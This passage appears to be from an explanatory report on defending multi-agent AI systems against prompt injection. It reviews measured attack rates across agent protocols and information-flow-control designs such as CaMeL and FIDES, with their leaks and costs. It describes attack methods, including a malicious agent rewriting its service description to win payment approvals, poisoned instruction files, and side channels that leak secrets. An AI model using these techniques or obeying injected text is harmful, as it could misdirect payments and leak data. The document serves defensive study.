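Måløy describes his attack as one of the first public demonstrations of this kind of spread in a mainstream office suite. An earlier demonstration, Morris II (2024), used prompts that replicated themselves through AI email assistants.

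### From a hostile message to a changed outcome

Måløy's test shows that hostile content can survive two hand-offs, but it does not measure how often the next component would reject it. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured that rate for agents that exchange work over three protocols: A2A; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which uses decentralised identities; and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which routes messages through a central coordinator.

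Their attacker is a legitimate participant that has valid credentials and controls only what its role allows it to publish or return. It makes little difference to the agents receiving its messages whether the participant is lying or repeating a poisoned document.

The researchers wrote 975 tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, each with a harmless version and a version containing one hostile change. In one finance task, a coordinator asks a service whether a batch of payments is approved, and a payment operator then holds or releases the batch. In the hostile version, the attacker rewrites the description of its own service so that the coordinator chooses it. The operator may then accept that service's false approval and release the payments, or check the evidence and hold them.

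Liu and colleagues followed the hostile change through six stages: it enters the system, reaches its target, the target uses it, it passes to another agent, it changes a decision, and it affects the outcome. They calculated two rates from the tasks where both versions ran to completion:

local success = tasks where the hostile change worked at its first target / completed tasks,

consequence rate = local successes that changed the outcome / all local successes.

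They ran every task with three models, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the table gives the range across them. In a content attack, a receiving agent treats a returned claim as an established fact or as permission to act.

| Protocol | All attacks: local success | All attacks: consequence rate | Content attacks: local success | Content attacks: consequence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 98–100% | 83–86% | 98–100% | 89–92% |
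| ANP | 87–92% | 63–81% | 89–97% | 7–19% |
| BCS | 72–91% | 82–97% | 79–100% | 48–99% |

An attack's local success rate is a poor predictor of harm. With GPT-5.6 Terra on ANP, content attacks succeeded locally 89.1% of the time, but only 12.6% of those successes had consequences, or roughly 11% of completed tasks. Attacks that changed where messages went succeeded locally only 56.7% of the time, but 92.7% of those successes had consequences, or roughly 53% of completed tasks. A company that measured only local success would defend against content attacks first, even though the routing attacks had consequences more often.

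In many of the harmless outcomes, a later agent asked for more evidence, refused an action that lacked proof of authority, or wrote its own script to check a claim. Liu and colleagues can only suggest why the protocols differ so much. The consequences were simulated records and decisions. The same model ran the agents and judged unclear outcomes, so its judgments could share the agents' errors. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, which develops BCS.

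The study also measured how well a model could identify the responsible agent afterwards, using the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). With each protocol's own logs, the average score was 29.7%, and ANP's was zero. The average rose to 95.5% when the logs also linked the choice of an agent, the delivery of its message, the use of that message and the final effect. The furniture maker would need the same links to trace the wiki page back to the supplier's agent, and would also need the supplier's records to trace it to the original email.

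Liu and colleagues tested a guard on the finance tasks. It can let an agent use a returned result as data but not as authority for an action, and this restriction stays with the result when it passes to later agents. Average local success fell from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the consequence rate fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that harmful outcomes fell from roughly 56% to 17% of completed tasks. About 5% of tasks no longer finished, rising to 23% for one class of attack on BCS.

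### Labels and rules outside the model

When the explicit evidence is unclear, that guard uses a language model to decide. Information-flow control uses ordinary software instead. Every value carries a label for its origin, and fixed rules determine what labelled data may influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, links the method to computer-security research from the 1970s and explains that unsafe behaviour can come from what a text influences as well as what it contains. For example, a sentence with no command in it is dangerous if it determines who gets paid.

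Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks a value as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. A value derived from several others is trusted only if all of them are, and its permitted readers are those who may read every source:

T ⊔ U = U,

{clerk, finance chief, supplier} ∩ {clerk, finance chief} = {clerk, finance chief},

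where ⊔ means combining two labels. If the assistant drafts a note from an invoice that the supplier may read and a price calculation that it may not, the note can go to the finance chief but not to the supplier.

Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the request and all its inputs are trusted.
- A message goes out only if every recipient is a permitted reader of its contents.

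The wording of a hostile text can't change the result, because the software checks only the labels.

A simple version of this system soon becomes useless. Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's context influenced its output, so the software has to give the output the same label as the least trusted content in the context. After the assistant reads one outside email, it can't take any consequential action for the rest of the task.

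Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, address this by building on an idea Simon Willison published in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and requests tools but doesn't read untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

### CaMeL writes the program first

In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the privileged model writes a complete program before any model reads outside data. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to email the supplier the amount on its latest invoice.

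1. The privileged model sees only her request. It writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and emails it to the supplier's address in the company's address book.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the invoice and labels it untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount, which keeps the untrusted label.
4. The interpreter checks the labels of the message and the recipient before sending the email.

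An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step, because the program already exists, but it can still change the amount. If the program took the recipient's address from the invoice, the attacker could change that too, unless the check in step 4 stopped it.

CaMeL's designers did not prove that its tracking is complete, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets a flag to "yes", changes it to "no" if an account balance is low, and sends an email if the flag is still "yes". CaMeL labels the flag secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the flag stays "yes" without a secret label, so CaMeL allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high.

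The second leak occurs outside the interpreter. When the policy blocks a program, ordinary software that CaMeL doesn't track lets the model try again. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret through whether it was blocked, and with enough attempts an attacker could work out the whole secret.

### FIDES hides what would limit the plan

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, has its planning model choose one step at a time, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start. The software hides any tool result that would lower the trust level of the model's context. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to read the haulier's latest email and add a delivery to her calendar if the email proposes a date.

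1. The planning model requests the email. The software stores the text under a variable name and shows the model only that name.
2. The planning model has a quarantined model check whether the email proposes a date, with the output limited to yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the answer. The answer is untrusted, but the policy can accept it because a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.
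4. The quarantined model extracts the date into a second variable.
5. The planning model requests a calendar entry with that variable. The software checks the policy, then gives the date to the calendar tool.

A hostile email could produce a false "yes" or a wrong date, but it could not make the planning model forward the company's invoices, because that model never reads the email.

Costa and colleagues prove that a system of this kind can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data doesn't flow directly to places where an outsider could read it. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails customers only when their payments are late, sending an email reveals that the customer's payment is late. The researchers consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would block nearly every outwardly visible action after the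 agent had read a secret.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested this gap with 40 cases in which data influenced an action only through the agent's choices. FIDES missed 23, while NeuroTaint, the tracker the paper introduces, missed three.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace, and 36 goals for attackers who plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 planted attacks. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on, after the researchers discounted three that AgentDojo scored as successes.

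The score of zero depends on correct labels. The researchers labelled a type of data untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has no list of the attacks that will use its own files. The result is good evidence that the software enforces its labels, but not that a company would assign the right ones. The tests also left out the yes-or-no answers of step 3 because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

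The next table shows the share of tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1 completed without an attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

The simple averages are 84% for the unprotected agent, 44% for the ordinary agent with policy checks, and 61% for FIDES with the checks. FIDES therefore recovers about 17 of the 40 points that an ordinary agent loses to the checks, but a company that switched to it from an unprotected agent would still lose about 23 points. Costa and colleagues also report a gap of only 6.3% between FIDES and the ordinary agent when neither has policy checks.

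The policy should block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an indirect prompt injection works.

CaMeL shows a similar loss. Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, and CaMeL completed 18 of the 48 runs with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. The policies matter even though the privileged model writes the program in advance. In one task, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could run any tool the file named. With the policies off, an attacker used this to get around the separation between the two models.

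### The 2026 successors

Three designs from 2026 build on methods from programming-language research:

- Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, have the model write programs in Haskell, a language whose compiler can reject a program that breaks a rule before it runs. Their example is an agent that compiles a bibliography. Only one function, which fetches entries from a chosen database, can produce a "trusted entry", and the function that writes the file accepts nothing else. The agent can sort and filter the entries freely but can't invent one.
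- *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which does something similar in the language Scala. The agent handles classified data only inside a wrapper and never sees the plain text.
- Garby and colleagues built their own small language and an agent, Randori, that runs in it. A computer-checked proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes. When a task requires acting on untrusted data, the program has to endorse the data explicitly, so a reviewer can find each exception.

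Garby and colleagues compare the results but warn that the models, attacks and number of runs differ. In the Slack environment, the Haskell system resisted all 105 attacks against it, but enforcing the policies reduced the tasks it completed from 15 of 21 to 8. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks.

Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. That result overstates how well Randori resists attacks, because about two-thirds of them needed tools that the program for the user's task would never call. The other 423 attacks were harder tests, and both successes were among them.

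In both cases, the user had told the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program endorsed the file, as the task required. Without the endorsement, both the attack and the user's legitimate task failed. The same kind of attack succeeded against CaMeL in its designers' tests.

### Labels that disappear

A label protects a value only while the software tracks the label. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* argues that CaMeL's labels are lost once a value enters the model's conversation, for example in a summary. FIDES keeps a label for the whole conversation, but it can't track text that a user copies into another program.

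In the bank-notice example, the supplier's system might label the notice untrusted, but the furniture maker gets only the text unless the two companies have agreed on a format for labels. Even then, the furniture maker would rely on the supplier to label everything correctly. It could instead treat every reply from the supplier's agent as untrusted, which is safer but prevents the assistant from acting on genuine replies.

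The clerk can also remove a label without noticing. FIDES normally treats the user's messages as trusted, so if she reads the false account number in one answer and types it into her next request, the number counts as trusted.

### When almost everything is untrusted

Labels can also spread to too many documents. Copilot in Word can base a draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, according to The Hacker News. If one in ten of a company's items comes from outside, and Copilot draws 20 independently, the chance that at least one is untrusted is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Most such drafts would therefore be labeled untrusted, and so would later drafts based on them.

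*Ghost in the Agent* measured how often this produces false alarms. In 140 cases where the untrusted data had no effect on the action, FIDES flagged 94 and NeuroTaint flagged one. NeuroTaint did worse when several sources covered the same topic, wrongly flagging all 14 such cases, compared with 9 for FIDES.

A company can reduce the number of items labeled untrusted by having someone approve them, or by relabeling documents as trusted when they pass a filter for injected instructions. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such filters can weaken the guarantee. Asking the user to confirm each blocked action risks prompt fatigue.

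### False facts without an action

When the clerk asks which account the supplier uses, Costa and colleagues' policies would not stop the assistant from giving a false number, because they check tool calls and treat answers to the user as harmless. The researchers say FIDES doesn't prevent manipulation that changes only the text. The application could display the answer's untrusted label or block the answer, but blocking would also withhold many correct answers.

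The same limit applies to Måløy's attack. If Copilot had labelled each draft according to its least trusted source, the first-quarter report would have carried a warning into the next session. But halving the figures in a draft changes only text, so rules for consequential actions and outgoing messages would not have prevented the change.

When a false fact leads to an action, the outcome depends on what the policy checks. For payments in AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues checked whether the request to pay was trusted, but not whether the account number was. The clerk's genuine request to pay the supplier would pass this check even if the account number was a false one from the wiki.

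The furniture maker could close that gap by making the payment tool accept bank details only from approved finance records, using the method from the bibliography example. The assistant could still tell the clerk the false number, and she could enter it on the bank's website herself.
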